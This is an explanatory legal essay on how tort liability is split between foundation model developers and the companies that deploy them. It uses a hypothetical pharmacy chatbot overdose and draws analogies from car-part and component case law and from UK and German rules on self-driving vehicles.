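# Allocating legal liability between foundation model developers and downstream deployers

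## Who makes an AI product, and what does liability law decide?

Companies that sell AI products often build them on models that other companies trained. If a product injures someone, a court may have to decide whether the model's developer, the company that sold the product, or both must pay. Lawyers call this the allocation of liability. Courts have about a century of experience allocating liability for cars and their parts, but very little for AI. Their decisions determine whether an injured person collects anything and affect how much each company has reason to spend on preventing injuries.

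The model underlying an AI product is usually a foundation model, also called a general model. A developer trains it on extremely broad data, including much of the text on the internet, and other companies adapt it to their own purposes. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts it with the narrow models that dominated commercial AI until recently, which might steer a car or diagnose a disease but not both. A foundation model can write software, answer customers and carry out its own plans online, so its developer cannot list all its uses in advance. The companies that choose those uses did not train the model, and much of the legal difficulty comes from this division between training and use.

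### The companies in the chain

A hypothetical pharmacy chain wants an assistant on its website to answer questions about medicines. It pays a developer for access to a model instead of training one. It then writes standing instructions for the model (the prompt), connects its own database of medicines and doses, adds an automatic check on the answers, and puts the assistant online under its own name.

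The developer is the company that trains the model. The integrator adapts the model and builds it into a product, and the deployer puts that product into use with customers or staff. The pharmacy is both integrator and deployer, which is common, though it could have bought the assistant ready-made from a software firm. The user is the customer who types the question. The injured person may be someone else, such as a child whose parent followed the advice.

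Sources use these names differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the company that adapts the model, while the EU AI Act calls the maker of the finished system its "provider".

Real supply chains are also more complicated than the pharmacy's. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started from 36 large model providers, collected over 13,000 public documents, and found about 9,700 organisations with some tie to one another. OpenAI alone appears as a research lab, a model supplier and the deployer of a chatbot. User data often flows back to the companies that train the models, so the chain is closer to a network than a line. The true network is presumably denser still, because private deals are missing from public documents.

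### What each company can see and change

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that responsibility should follow control, among other things, and control over an AI product lies in several hands. For the pharmacy's assistant it looks roughly like this:

| | Developer | Pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Chooses and filters it | Sees a summary at best |
| Safeguards inside the model | Builds and tests them | Can test them only from outside |
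| Instructions (prompts) | Can set general limits | Writes them |
| Connected data | Does not know what it contains | Supplies and corrects it |
| Choice of use | Can forbid some uses in its terms | Decides who asks, and about what |
| Monitoring | Can see patterns across many customers | Sees its own customers' questions and complaints |

Neither the developer nor the deployer knows enough on its own to judge whether the assistant is safe. Reed and colleagues write that developers know the limitations and failure modes of their models but not how customers will use them. The companies that adapt the models are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they customise them for the settings where people get hurt. Developers keep some knowledge commercially confidential, and some risks are still unknown to everyone.

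*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) notes that a small firm selling directly to customers may lack the power or access to fix a problem it has found. The UK government has acknowledged that businesses using AI may be "on the hook" for risks they cannot fully understand or mitigate, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Failures are also hard to trace. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins and Klyman, 2025) finds that AI supply chains are not modular enough for a company to isolate a faulty part and correct it easily.

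Much of the table depends on how the developer supplies the model. Many developers sell access through an interface, so the pharmacy's software sends each question to the developer's computers and receives an answer. The developer keeps the weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work, on its own computers. It can therefore watch for misuse, repair a fault for every customer at once, or cut a customer off. The pharmacy gets those repairs for free, but it may also get changes it did not ask for, so that an assistant it tested in March runs on a slightly different model in April.

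Other developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and fine-tune it (train it further for a particular task). Fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards, on purpose or by accident, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Teichmann reports that EU lawmakers relaxed some of the developer's duties for openly released models for this reason, and that the burden shifts to whoever deploys the model. One objection is that the developer chose to give up control and could foresee that someone would remove the safeguards.

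### Suing, paying and contracting

"Who is liable?" can mean whom the injured person can sue, who bears the cost in the end, or what the companies may settle between themselves by contract.

Suppose a customer loses $1 million, sues the pharmacy, whose name is on the website, and collects the whole sum. The judge finds the developer 60% responsible, so the pharmacy has recourse against it, meaning a right to recover some or all of what it paid from another liable party. Without a contractual limit, the pharmacy could recover $600,000. But its contract caps everything the developer owes it at $50,000, so the pharmacy bears $950,000 of the loss, although the judge held it only 40% responsible. A contract can also shift losses to the developer through an indemnity, a promise by the developer to cover the pharmacy's losses from claims.

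*Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* reports that under English law, contract will generally be the main way companies in the AI supply chain divide liability, and that they may share out risk and limit liability as they see fit. The paper is Whittaker's summary of a July 2026 legal statement on AI harms by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law. Whittaker is a member of the taskforce's expert group. An injured customer, however, has signed nothing with the developer. Under American product law, a seller can still be liable to a user who never bought anything from it. This rule comes from section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential 1965 summary of the law that most states have adopted on this point.

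### Fault, defects and causes

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. According to a Lawfare explainer, the injured person must show that the defendant more likely than not owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. A shopkeeper who mops the floor and puts out no warning sign has probably been negligent towards a customer who slips. When courts judge whether care was reasonable, they give weight to safety statutes and to industry standards and customs, according to another Lawfare article, so a young industry has some influence over the standard it is held to.

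Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the best main rule for foundation models because it is flexible enough for a technology with so many uses, though most earlier writing on AI liability preferred other regimes. That flexibility can favour the developer of a general model. Whittaker writes that under English law such a developer is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested, while the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be.

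Under strict liability, a manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took care. If a rung of a new ladder snaps, the ladder's maker is liable even if it inspected every rung. The injured person must still show a defect. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, describes a driver who crashed into a bicycle shop. Nothing suggested that the car had malfunctioned, so the shop's owners could not rely on strict liability for defective products. The item must also count as a product in law. In England, Whittaker notes, a purely software system probably falls outside the strict liability statute, and the Law Commission plans to review the point.

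American courts sort defects into three kinds. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter, reprints the definitions from the Restatement (Third) of 1998:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a cracked rung on one ladder out of thousands.
- A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk and its omission leaves the product not reasonably safe. If the whole line of ladders tips over because the base is too narrow, and a wider base was practical, the design is defective.
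- A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and their omission has the same result. An aluminium ladder with no label about power lines is an example.

Only the test for manufacturing defects applies regardless of how much care was taken. The tests for design and warnings depend on what was foreseeable and reasonable, so they are close to negligence. Since a developer normally gives every customer the same model, complaints about a model will mostly concern its design or warnings, and "strict" liability may be less strict for AI than its name suggests. The wording also means that a seller's product can be defective because a *predecessor* in the chain of distribution failed to adopt the safer design.

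Courts must also decide causation, usually by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" what the defendant did. This can be hard even when the product is a truck. In a Texas case that CALI reprints, the rear axle of a nearly new Ford came loose and the truck hit two parked cars. The owner argued that the loose axle caused the crash, and Ford argued that the crash tore the axle loose. A jury sided with the owner by 11 to 1 and awarded $215,380. An accident alone was not sufficient proof of a defect, and in 2007 the state's supreme court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jurors that they must find a departure from Ford's specifications.

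Someone else's act can also break the chain of causation. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports the English taskforce's view that when someone misuses an AI system to do harm, its developer or deployer will probably not have to pay, except where the system's danger was obvious or the company ought to have stopped the misuse. The taskforce thinks the company could be liable for harm the AI causes while acting autonomously, unless that was unforeseeable. Where several companies contributed, Whittaker adds, a court may relax the "but for" test and ask whether each one materially contributed to the damage.

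When two parties are liable for the same harm, a court needs a rule for dividing the damages. Suppose two careless drivers collide and injure a pedestrian, whose losses are $100,000, and the court assigns 80% of the responsibility to the first driver and 20% to the second. Under joint and several liability, the pedestrian can collect all $100,000 from either driver, who can then seek reimbursement for the other's share. Under proportionate liability, each driver owes only their own share. If the first driver is bankrupt, the second must pay the full $100,000 under joint and several liability but only $20,000 under proportionate liability, which leaves the pedestrian with $80,000 in uncompensated losses. Some American states follow one of these rules, and others use various mixtures of them. Most also reduce the award if the injured person was careless.

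AI makes each company's percentage of responsibility harder to determine. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a chain in which one company supplies the data, a second trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it, and notes that each one's contribution is difficult to prove. Under joint and several liability, this is mainly a problem for the companies when they seek recourse from one another, but under proportionate liability it can become a problem for the injured person.

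### One overdose, three accidents

In the pharmacy example, a customer has a prescription for a liquid painkiller. The right dose is 10 milligrams, and the liquid contains 2 milligrams per millilitre, so the customer should take 5 millilitres. The only instruction on the label is "take as directed". The customer asks the assistant how much to pour, and the assistant answers 25 millilitres, five times too much. The customer follows the advice, spends weeks in hospital and loses $1 million in medical costs and earnings. The pharmacy uses the model through the developer's interface. Its automatic check compares the dose in milligrams with the safe maximum and sends anything higher to a human pharmacist.

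In version A, the model makes the error. The pharmacy's data are right and its check is on, but the model converts milligrams to millilitres incorrectly when people phrase the question in a certain way. The check passes the answer because 10 milligrams is a safe dose. The same flaw turns up in a hospital's discharge app and a care home's scheduling tool, both built on the same model. The developer could fix all three products with one repair. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that changes to the model reduce some risks, such as the reproduction of sensitive training data, more reliably than overlapping safeguards built by every downstream company. Still, the pharmacy could have tested some questions about volumes before it opened the assistant to patients.

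In version B, the pharmacy has wrongly entered the dose in its database as 50 milligrams. The model correctly converts that figure to 25 millilitres. The check would have stopped the answer, but the pharmacy had switched it off because it sent staff too many questions. The developer could not see the database. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* would move liability downstream when a company removes safety guardrails from a model it reaches through an interface. The pharmacy switched off its own check instead, but the case for holding it responsible is at least as strong.

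In version C every part meets its specification. The database records the strength of the medicine as "2", meaning milligrams per millilitre, as its manual describes. The model, also as documented, reads a strength without units as milligrams per 5-millilitre spoonful. It therefore treats the medicine as five times weaker than it is and calculates a dose of 25 millilitres. The check receives the dose as 10 milligrams and passes it. Reed and colleagues describe risks of this kind, which arise when different companies' technologies interact and may not appear until the product is in use. The developer can point out that it never saw the database, and the pharmacy that it used a documented model and correct data. But the pharmacy joined the two, and for physical products courts have a special rule about the maker of a component that was sound until another company built it into something else.

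## When does the maker of a car part answer for a crash?

Courts first decided what the seller of a finished car owes for parts it bought from others. In 1916 New York's highest court held a car maker liable for failing to inspect a wheel it had bought from a supplier. By the 1960s a car maker could be liable for a defective part even if no inspection would have found the defect. Courts settled the supplier's liability later, and it depends mainly on whether the part was itself defective.

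### A wheel and a set of brakes

Donald MacPherson was in his Buick, going about eight miles an hour, when the defective wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled. The wheel collapsed and he was thrown out of the car. Buick had bought the wheel from the Imperial Wheel Company of Flint, Michigan, a reputable firm that had supplied it with 80,000 wheels, none of which had previously been found to have bad wood. Buick relied on Imperial to test the wheels and did not test them itself.

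Before *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), a manufacturer generally owed a duty of care only to its immediate buyer, which in this case was a car dealer. Courts made exceptions for poisons, explosives and other inherently dangerous things, and Cardozo extended the exception to cars. He held that a manufacturer owes care to people other than the buyer if the product is reasonably certain to endanger life when carelessly made and the manufacturer knows that those people will use it without testing it again. Buick had designed the car to go fifty miles an hour and had given it three seats, yet it argued that it had to protect only the dealer, who was almost the only person sure not to ride in it.

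Buick also pointed to Imperial's good reputation. Cardozo replied that Buick was a manufacturer, "responsible for the finished product", and had to put the components through "ordinary and simple tests". There was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the bad wood. An employer who buys a tool for a worker may trust the toolmaker because making tools is not the employer's business, but Buick's business was making cars. Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented, writing that at eight miles an hour the wheel was no more dangerous than the same wheel on a horse-drawn carriage, whose maker would have owed the passenger nothing.

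The decision left open whether MacPherson could have sued Imperial. A careless wheel maker usually hurts someone only if the car maker then fails to inspect the wheel, and Cardozo thought this second failure might make the wheel maker's carelessness too remote from the injury to create liability.

MacPherson's claim rested on negligence, so a car maker that tested its wheels properly and missed a hidden flaw would have owed him nothing. A California case about a power tool later removed the need to prove negligence. *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc* (Traynor, 1963) made manufacturers strictly liable for defects in products they sell knowing nobody will inspect them before use. A year later, Traynor applied the rule to a car.

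Chester Vandermark had owned his new Ford for about six weeks when it pulled to the right on a freeway. He could not steer it back, and it hit a light post, seriously injuring him and his sister. Their expert blamed the master cylinder, which pushes fluid to the brakes. The expert thought a piston had not slid back far enough after Vandermark released the pedal, trapping fluid that heated up and expanded until it applied the brakes. Dirt, a wrong-sized part or poor assembly could have caused this, but the crash had done too much damage for anyone to tell whether the cylinder had been properly installed.

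In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co*, California's supreme court revived claims against Ford that the trial judge had thrown out. Traynor (1964) wrote that strict liability covers defects whatever their source, so the maker of a completed product cannot escape liability by tracing the defect to a part that another company supplied. Ford had blamed its dealers rather than a supplier, because the car had passed through two other dealers before reaching the one that sold it, and that dealer had removed the power steering unit. The court's statement about suppliers was therefore a general statement of the rule, but the same reasoning applies to dealers. Ford could leave final inspections and adjustments to its dealers, but it could not hand over its duty to deliver a car free from dangerous defects, so Vandermark did not have to work out which company had introduced the fault.

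The dealer was strictly liable too, although a jury had cleared it of negligence. Traynor reasoned that a retailer is sometimes the only company an injured person can realistically sue, and that a retailer can press the manufacturer to make safer products. The two companies can later divide the cost between themselves.

### When the part itself is defective

If the car maker is always liable for a bad part, the injured person may not need a claim against the supplier as well. New York's highest court took that view in a case about an airliner crash near La Guardia Airport. The mother of a passenger who died sued both Lockheed, which built the plane, and Kollsman, which supplied its altimeter. *Goldberg v. Kollsman Instrument Corp* (Desmond, 1963) allowed the strict liability claim against Lockheed but dismissed the one against Kollsman, because suing Lockheed gave passengers enough protection.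 Three of the seven judges dissented and called the choice of Lockheed arbitrary. If any company was to be liable without fault, they wrote, it should be the airline, which dealt with the passengers and was best placed to spread the cost of accidents.

The ruling against suing Kollsman applied only "for the present" and did not last. In Illinois, two milk distributors had bought a reconditioned truck from White Motor with brakes made by Bendix. The brakes failed and the truck hit a Chicago bus. The distributors paid for the damage to the bus and settled with the injured passengers, then sued White and Bendix to recover the money. Bendix objected that strict liability would force it to guarantee what White and the distributors did with its brakes. House (1965) answered in *Suvada v. White Motor Co* that the distributors still had to prove that the brakes were unreasonably dangerous, that this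 caused the damage, and that the brakes were already in that condition when they left Bendix. White had installed the brakes unchanged, so the court saw no reason to exempt Bendix from strict liability. The court was deciding only whether the claim could go ahead, and nobody had yet proved a defect.

New York changed its position eight years later, when the Appellate Division held in *Clark v. Bendix Corp* (1973) that a lower court had wrongly relied on the altimeter case in dismissing an injured buyer's claim against a component maker.

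A defective part therefore gives the injured person two companies to sue. The supplier's liability does not reduce the car maker's. The National Law Review's *How Far Is Too Far?* says that a manufacturer that builds a supplier's part into its own product effectively "buys" any liability that comes with the part.

### When the part is sound

The harder cases involve a part that works as it should in a finished product that is dangerous. The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which defines the three kinds of defect, gives two grounds in its section 5 for holding a component's seller liable:

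- The component is defective in itself, and the defect causes the harm.
- The seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the design of the product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

A wheel supplier is liable if its wheels are defective, even if it knew nothing about the car's design. If the wheels are sound, it is liable only if it helped design the car around them and the combination was dangerous.

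Tennessee's supreme court adopted section 5 after an accident in Sharp's microwave-oven factory, where a line of six Komatsu presses stamped sheets of metal. Each press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the line if a hand breaks it. Another company, Orii, had drawn the line's layout to Sharp's specifications. The layout put an unloading robot inside the beam of the last press, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. McArthur Davis reached in to remove a scrap of metal, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. Davis's own expert said he was criticizing the line, not the press as a separate product.

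A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, and the appeals court asked Tennessee's judges about state law on components. Drowota (2001), in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation*, found that every court to face the question had accepted the component rule, and held that Tennessee did too. The Tennessee court did not decide whether Komatsu was liable. California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, also follows section 5.

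The official comments on section 5 call it "unjust and inefficient" to hold a supplier liable only because someone else used its sound part badly. If Komatsu were liable in such cases, it would need experts in its customers' factories to check layouts it had no part in designing. In one of the earlier decisions Drowota quotes, the court concluded that the drawbacks of such liability, including "stifled innovation", would outweigh the benefit of giving injured people another company to collect from.

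The argument is strongest for parts with many uses. Fischer (2002), in *Product Liability*, gives the example of a sound bolt in a badly designed car. The bolt's maker is far less able than the car's designer to discover the car's defects. A real example is Teflon, which its manufacturer developed for industrial uses and sold in very small quantities to makers of medical implants. When implants injured patients, courts consistently held that the Teflon manufacturer had no duty to assess whether Teflon was suitable for implants. Fischer argues that the opposite ruling would have given the manufacturer a strong incentive to stop selling Teflon for any medical purpose, including good ones. The implant makers can do the research themselves and include the cost in their prices. The Teflon manufacturer must still test its product for the uses it intends and warn of the risks of those uses.

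One objection is that the maker of the finished product may be bankrupt, leaving nobody to pay the injured person. *The Buck Stops Here*, a Florida Bar Journal article that supports section 5, replies that most product lawsuits carry this risk, and that it does not justify pursuing a supplier merely because the supplier has money. That may be fair to the supplier, but it leaves the injured person with the loss.

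It is not always clear whether a part is sound. A tyre that bursts because of a flaw is plainly defective, but Fischer asks about a tyre whose grip is wrong for one particular model of car. Much depends on how many uses the part has and how many of them are dangerous:

- A replacement liner for above-ground swimming pools had no depth markings, and a man was injured when he dived in without knowing how deep the water was. A liner of that kind has only one use, so the court expected its maker to make it safe for that use and held the maker liable.
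- An air valve went into many kinds of machine. It could leave pressure in the lines after a machine had been switched off, and a worker clearing a jam was hurt when the machine's plates closed on him. There was evidence that one set of warnings and instructions would have suited every buyer of the valve, and the judge let the claim go to a jury.
- A vehicle switch, in a case under Ohio law that the National Law Review describes, failed only if it had constant power, was mounted at certain angles and was exposed to a strong enough vacuum from the brake system. The court applied the component rule in the switch maker's favour.

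In Fischer's view, most cases depend on questions like these, about whether the part itself has a design or warning defect. Suppliers are rarely involved enough in designing the finished product for the other ground to apply.

### What counts as taking part in the design

Under the comments on section 5, a supplier's involvement is substantial if the buyer invites it to design a part specifically for the finished product, or to help change the product so that the part will fit. It is also substantial if the supplier plays a substantial role in choosing which part the product needs. Giving technical advice about its own part is not enough by itself.

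Suppose a brake company sells a car maker a standard brake and explains how to bolt it on. The car maker's stability software misreads the brake's signals and locks the wheels in the rain. The brake company is not liable, because the brake was sound and the company only gave advice about it. If its engineers had instead spent six months helping to rewrite the software to suit the brake, a court could hold the brake company liable alongside the car maker because it helped integrate the part, even if the brake passes every test on its own. The plaintiff in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a chatbot, has made the same argument about Google's participation.

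In a Rhode Island case that applied the test, a contractor built a conveyor belt without a guard where the belt met a pulley, and a worker's arm was caught there. A firm called Colmar had been told the length, width, speed and type of motor, and had then chosen and supplied the parts. The court dismissed the claim against the pulley's manufacturer, which had played no part in the design, but ruled that a jury could find Colmar liable.

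Fischer doubts the ruling on Colmar. Colmar said the guard had to be custom-made on site. If so, helping with the design gave it no practical way to prevent the accident. Fischer prefers three questions from *Verge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1978). Ford had sold a truck chassis that another company, Leach, turned into a garbage truck. The truck had no reversing alarm and backed into a man. The court asked at what stage companies in the trade usually fit such an alarm, which company knew more about the danger, and at what stage fitting one was most practical. It held that Ford was not liable, because many trucks built on the chassis would not need an alarm and Leach knew more about garbage trucks.

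The same questions can count against a supplier that had no part in the design. In another case, a gasoline tanker had to keep its diesel engine running while it unloaded, and the engine could suck in fumes and catch fire. The court applied the *Verge* questions and found enough of a dispute for trial over whether the engine maker should have warned the buyer to fit a shutoff valve. Although the engine maker didn't design the tanker, it may well have known more about how its engine behaves in gasoline fumes.

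### The buyer's drawings and the buyer's expertise

Suppliers often build parts to the buyer's drawings. In a New Jersey case, a metalworking firm made a tank for a system that decaffeinates coffee. The firm cut holes for safety devices, as the specifications required, but the system went into use without the devices. *The Buck Stops Here* reports that the firm had no duty to fit them or to warn the system's users. Following a buyer's specifications does not in itself count as substantial participation in the design.

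This protection ends if the supplier knows the design is excessively dangerous. The usual argument for sparing suppliers is the cost of studying someone else's product. Fischer notes that this argument no longer applies when the supplier already knows about the danger.

Courts also relieve suppliers of some duties to warn when the buyer is an expert. Under the usual version of this rule, a supplier that has adequately warned the maker of the finished product does not have to warn that company's customers. Shell sold a toxic chemical, with warnings, in 30-gallon containers. Kerr-McGee reformulated it and sold it in one-gallon jugs. When a jug broke in a family's garage and exposed them to the vapour, a Florida court held that Shell had no duty to warn the family directly. Judges consider how dangerous the product is, how reliably the buyer will pass on a warning, and how hard it would be for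 the supplier to reach every user.

Some courts go further in protecting suppliers. For example, a company that supplied silicone for breast implants did not have to warn even the implant makers, because the makers were far better placed to judge the risks of their own product and had substantially changed the material.

The defence is weaker when the supplier knows more than the buyer about a particular danger. According to Fischer, one maker of a general-purpose push-button switch faced possible liability for not telling a buyer that metal dust from the buyer's machine could make the button stick. The buyer was an expert in its own machine but did not necessarily know how the switch would behave inside it.

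### Parts that someone else adds later

A manufacturer may also sell a product that is harmless when it leaves the factory but needs a dangerous part to work. Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries served on US Navy ships whose pumps, blowers and turbines required asbestos. The manufacturers delivered much of this equipment as bare metal, and the Navy added the asbestos afterwards. Both men developed cancer and died. Their families apparently believed the Navy was immune from suit, and the companies that made the asbestos parts had gone bankrupt, so the families sued the equipment makers for failing to warn, since sailors who knew of the danger could have worn masks.

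Some lower courts had required a warning whenever a manufacturer could foresee that someone would use its product with a dangerous part, while others required none if the manufacturer had not made, sold or installed the part. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court took a middle position by six votes to three. A manufacturer must warn if its product requires the part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. A product also "requires" a part if the manufacturer tells buyers to add it, if the product is useless without it, or if the original contains a similar part that will need replacing.

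The majority thought that a rule based on foreseeability alone would make manufacturers consider every way their products might be combined with others and give users too many warnings. But a pump's maker knows what the complete pump will be like, while a company that sells asbestos may know only that its material could end up in many products.

In dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that the asbestos makers were best placed to warn about asbestos, and that sharing the duty would weaken their incentive to do so. He asked whether a seller of hot dog buns would have to warn about processed meat if other courts adopted the rule. The seller probably would not, since a bun does not require a sausage in the way that the Navy's turbines required insulation. Gorsuch also asked about substitutes, which is a harder question, because it is unclear whether a turbine "required" asbestos if a safer insulation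 existed but cost more or worked less well.

The decision left open whether the equipment makers were liable and sent the cases back for the trial court to apply the new test. That test is a rule only of maritime law, on which the Supreme Court is the final authority, as SCOTUSblog's *Justices affirm maritime liability for manufacturers of asbestos-dependent equipment* (2019) explains. State courts decide the ordinary law of negligence on land. The majority relied partly on maritime law's traditional concern for sailors and declined to say what the rule should be elsewhere. New York and Maryland courts had already adopted similar tests, while California's supreme court had refused to make manufacturers warn about products they do not design, make or sell. A driver injured by a part added to a car could cite *DeVries*, but a state court would not have to follow it.

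### Who answers to the injured driver

In an ordinary car case, the injured driver can sue the car maker whether the defect is in a supplier's part or in how the car maker combined the parts. The supplier is also liable if its part was defective or if it played a substantial role in a dangerous design. If the part was sound but the car was badly designed, usually only the car maker is liable.

In a Texas case, a garbage truck driver was injured when his truck rolled over, and he sued its maker, Crane. Crane tried to make Bostrom, which had supplied the driver's seat, cover its losses. But Crane had designed the truck and chosen the seat, and the driver's expert testified that the seat itself was not defective. *The Buck Stops Here* reports that the Texas Supreme Court therefore refused to let Crane recover from Bostrom.

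If the part was defective, the maker of the finished product may be able to recover money from the supplier. House distinguished dividing a loss among the companies responsible, as the judge did in the pharmacy example, from moving all of it to the one that should bear it. A car maker that paid an injured driver $1 million because of a supplier's defective brakes would recover part of that sum under the first approach and all of it under the second. In practice, the amount also depends on the supply contract and on whether the supplier can pay. The airbag maker Takata could not pay in full when its defective airbags drove it into bankruptcy.

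## Who answers for a crash when the car drives itself?

When a careless driver injures a cyclist, the cyclist claims against the driver, and the driver's insurer usually pays. The makers of the car and its parts matter only if a defect helped cause the crash. If the car was driving itself, there may be no careless driver to blame. To get compensation under ordinary law, the cyclist might then have to prove that the car was defective or that a company was negligent.

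Several countries have written laws for crashes involving self-driving cars. Most of these laws separate compensation for the injured person from responsibility for how the car drives, which covers traffic fines, criminal offences and a regulator's penalties. A company can therefore be responsible for the driving without having to compensate the injured person, though news reports often confuse the two.

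The laws also distinguish self-driving cars, in which nobody has to watch the road, from cars with driver assistance. A car with driver assistance may steer and brake, but a person must still watch the road and remains the driver. Tesla's Autopilot is driver assistance, despite its name.

### Britain: the insurer pays first

Britain dealt with compensation first. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, in force since April 2021, the insurer of an automated vehicle is liable for death, injury and most property damage that the vehicle causes while driving itself. A claimant must show that the vehicle caused the accident, at least in part, but does not have to prove a defect or anyone's carelessness. Some public bodies don't have to insure their vehicles, so they are liable as owners instead.

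Compulsory motor insurance normally covers the people a driver injures, but not the driver. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that if the car was driving itself, its insurer may also have to compensate the person in the driving seat. That person gets nothing if the accident was wholly due to their own negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate. As in other injury cases, damages fall if the injured person was partly to blame.

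Suppose an owner ignores a software update that they know is safety-critical, and the car crashes as a direct result, injuring the owner and a cyclist. Under the Act, the policy can exclude the owner's own injuries, but the insurer must still pay the cyclist. The insurer can then recover that money from the owner if the policy allows.

Once a judgment or settlement has fixed the amount, the insurer can try to recover it from anyone else who was liable to the cyclist, since they are "under the same liability" to the insurer. The law firm Clyde & Co, in *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 completes journey and receives Royal Assent* (2018), lists vehicle and software manufacturers among those the insurer might pursue.

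Suppose the insurer pays £1 million because the car failed to recognise a cyclist who was carrying a ladder. The insurer can recover that money only from someone who was legally liable to the cyclist. If it can prove that the car was defective, it can recover from the car's producer. If the car was as safe as the law required and nobody was negligent, the insurer bears the loss and presumably raises its premiums.

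The Act therefore shifts the difficult argument about defects from the cyclist to the insurer. An insurer can afford experts and may see the same fault in many claims. But it may decide that a £5,000 claim does not justify a £50,000 investigation, in which case the manufacturer pays nothing for a fault it could have repaired.

The insurer-pays-first rule applies only to vehicles officially listed as able to drive themselves safely. An accident in a car with driver assistance falls under ordinary law.

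### Britain: a named company answers for the driving

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with responsibility for the driving. The government must authorise a vehicle before it can drive itself on British roads, and each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity". The Scottish Law Commission, which helped to design the scheme, describes this entity as the vehicle manufacturer or software developer that puts the vehicle forward for authorisation. A public register will record the entity's name.

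The entity must make sure the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally without anyone watching it. If the car runs a red light, the regulator can fine the entity, order it to fix the problem, or suspend the vehicle's authorisation. The entity must also be "of good financial standing". The Department for Transport would expect it to have enough money to update the software for the life of the vehicle and to pay any penalties, though an overdraft or an insurance policy might count towards this.

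Vehicles that travel with nobody on board who could take over also need a licensed operator, which must detect and respond to problems during the journey, such as a breakdown. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) compare the role to that of a bus operator. An operator may hire other firms to maintain the vehicles or run the remote control room, but it keeps the legal responsibility. One company could therefore be responsible for how a robotaxi drives and another for looking after it on the road, or a single company could do both.

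Other vehicles will drive themselves for only part of a journey, for example on motorways. The person in the driving seat is then the "user-in-charge". They must be awake, sober and licensed, but need not watch the road. Part 2 of the Act protects them from prosecution for the way the car drives.

The protection has limits. Suppose the car reaches roadworks it cannot handle and signals the user to take over. If the user is still watching a film when the allotted time runs out, they become responsible for the driving. The Act doesn't set the time, but an international regulation on automated lane-keeping requires at least ten seconds. The user also remains responsible for parking offences after leaving the car, for unpaid tolls, and for deliberately tampering with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to.

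This immunity covers criminal offences only. Compensation still comes mainly from the insurer under the 2018 Act. The law firm CMS, in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, describes one way the entity might have to pay road users directly. If the entity breaches a regulatory requirement and someone suffers loss, or even "annoyance", the government can issue a redress notice. This would not help a cyclist hit by a car whose entity had followed all the rules.

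Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in operation:

- Since January 2026 the offences of tampering with a vehicle and fitting unsuitable parts have covered software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*.
- Since May 2026 companies have been able to seek permits for self-driving taxi and bus services, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons reports in *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026).
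- From 7 January 2027 sellers may not call a car "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has listed or authorised it as one.

The government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and without authorised vehicles there can be no self-driving entities or immune users. The statement was still a draft in September 2026, when the transport technology association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government aims to implement the whole Act in late 2027, according to Wikipedia's article on the Act.

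### Germany: the keeper pays

German victims were already in a better position. Under section 7 of the German Road Traffic Act, a car's keeper is strictly liable for injuries caused by its operation, unless the cause was something like a natural disaster. The injured person has never had to prove a defect or careless driving. The keeper is whoever runs the car for their own purposes and at their own expense, usually the owner. Keepers must carry insurance, and the injured person can claim directly from the insurer.

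When Germany legalised automated driving, it therefore kept this system and raised the limits. The keeper's strict liability for deaths and injuries in one accident is normally capped at €5 million, or €10 million if an automated driving function caused the harm. A human driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault.

An amendment in 2021 allowed vehicles without a driver in approved areas and divided the safety work among three parties:

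- The keeper must maintain the vehicle's systems and arrange for a technical supervisor.
- The technical supervisor is a person, often in a remote control room, who can shut the vehicle down or approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes.
- The manufacturer must assess the vehicle's risks, show that its electronics are secure against attack, and provide training for the people who operate it.

The cyclist still claims from the keeper's insurer. After paying, the insurer can pursue the manufacturer if the car was defective, or the supervisor if they were careless.

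According to the law firm Jones Day's *Who's Liable When AI Takes The Wheel?* (2025), a July 2025 study for the European Parliament recommended strict liability for a single operator of each high-risk AI system, ideally the company that controls a vehicle's driving system and earns money from it. A robotaxi company that is the keeper of its own fleet might fit that description. A family that owns a self-driving car would not, although under German law the family's insurer pays.

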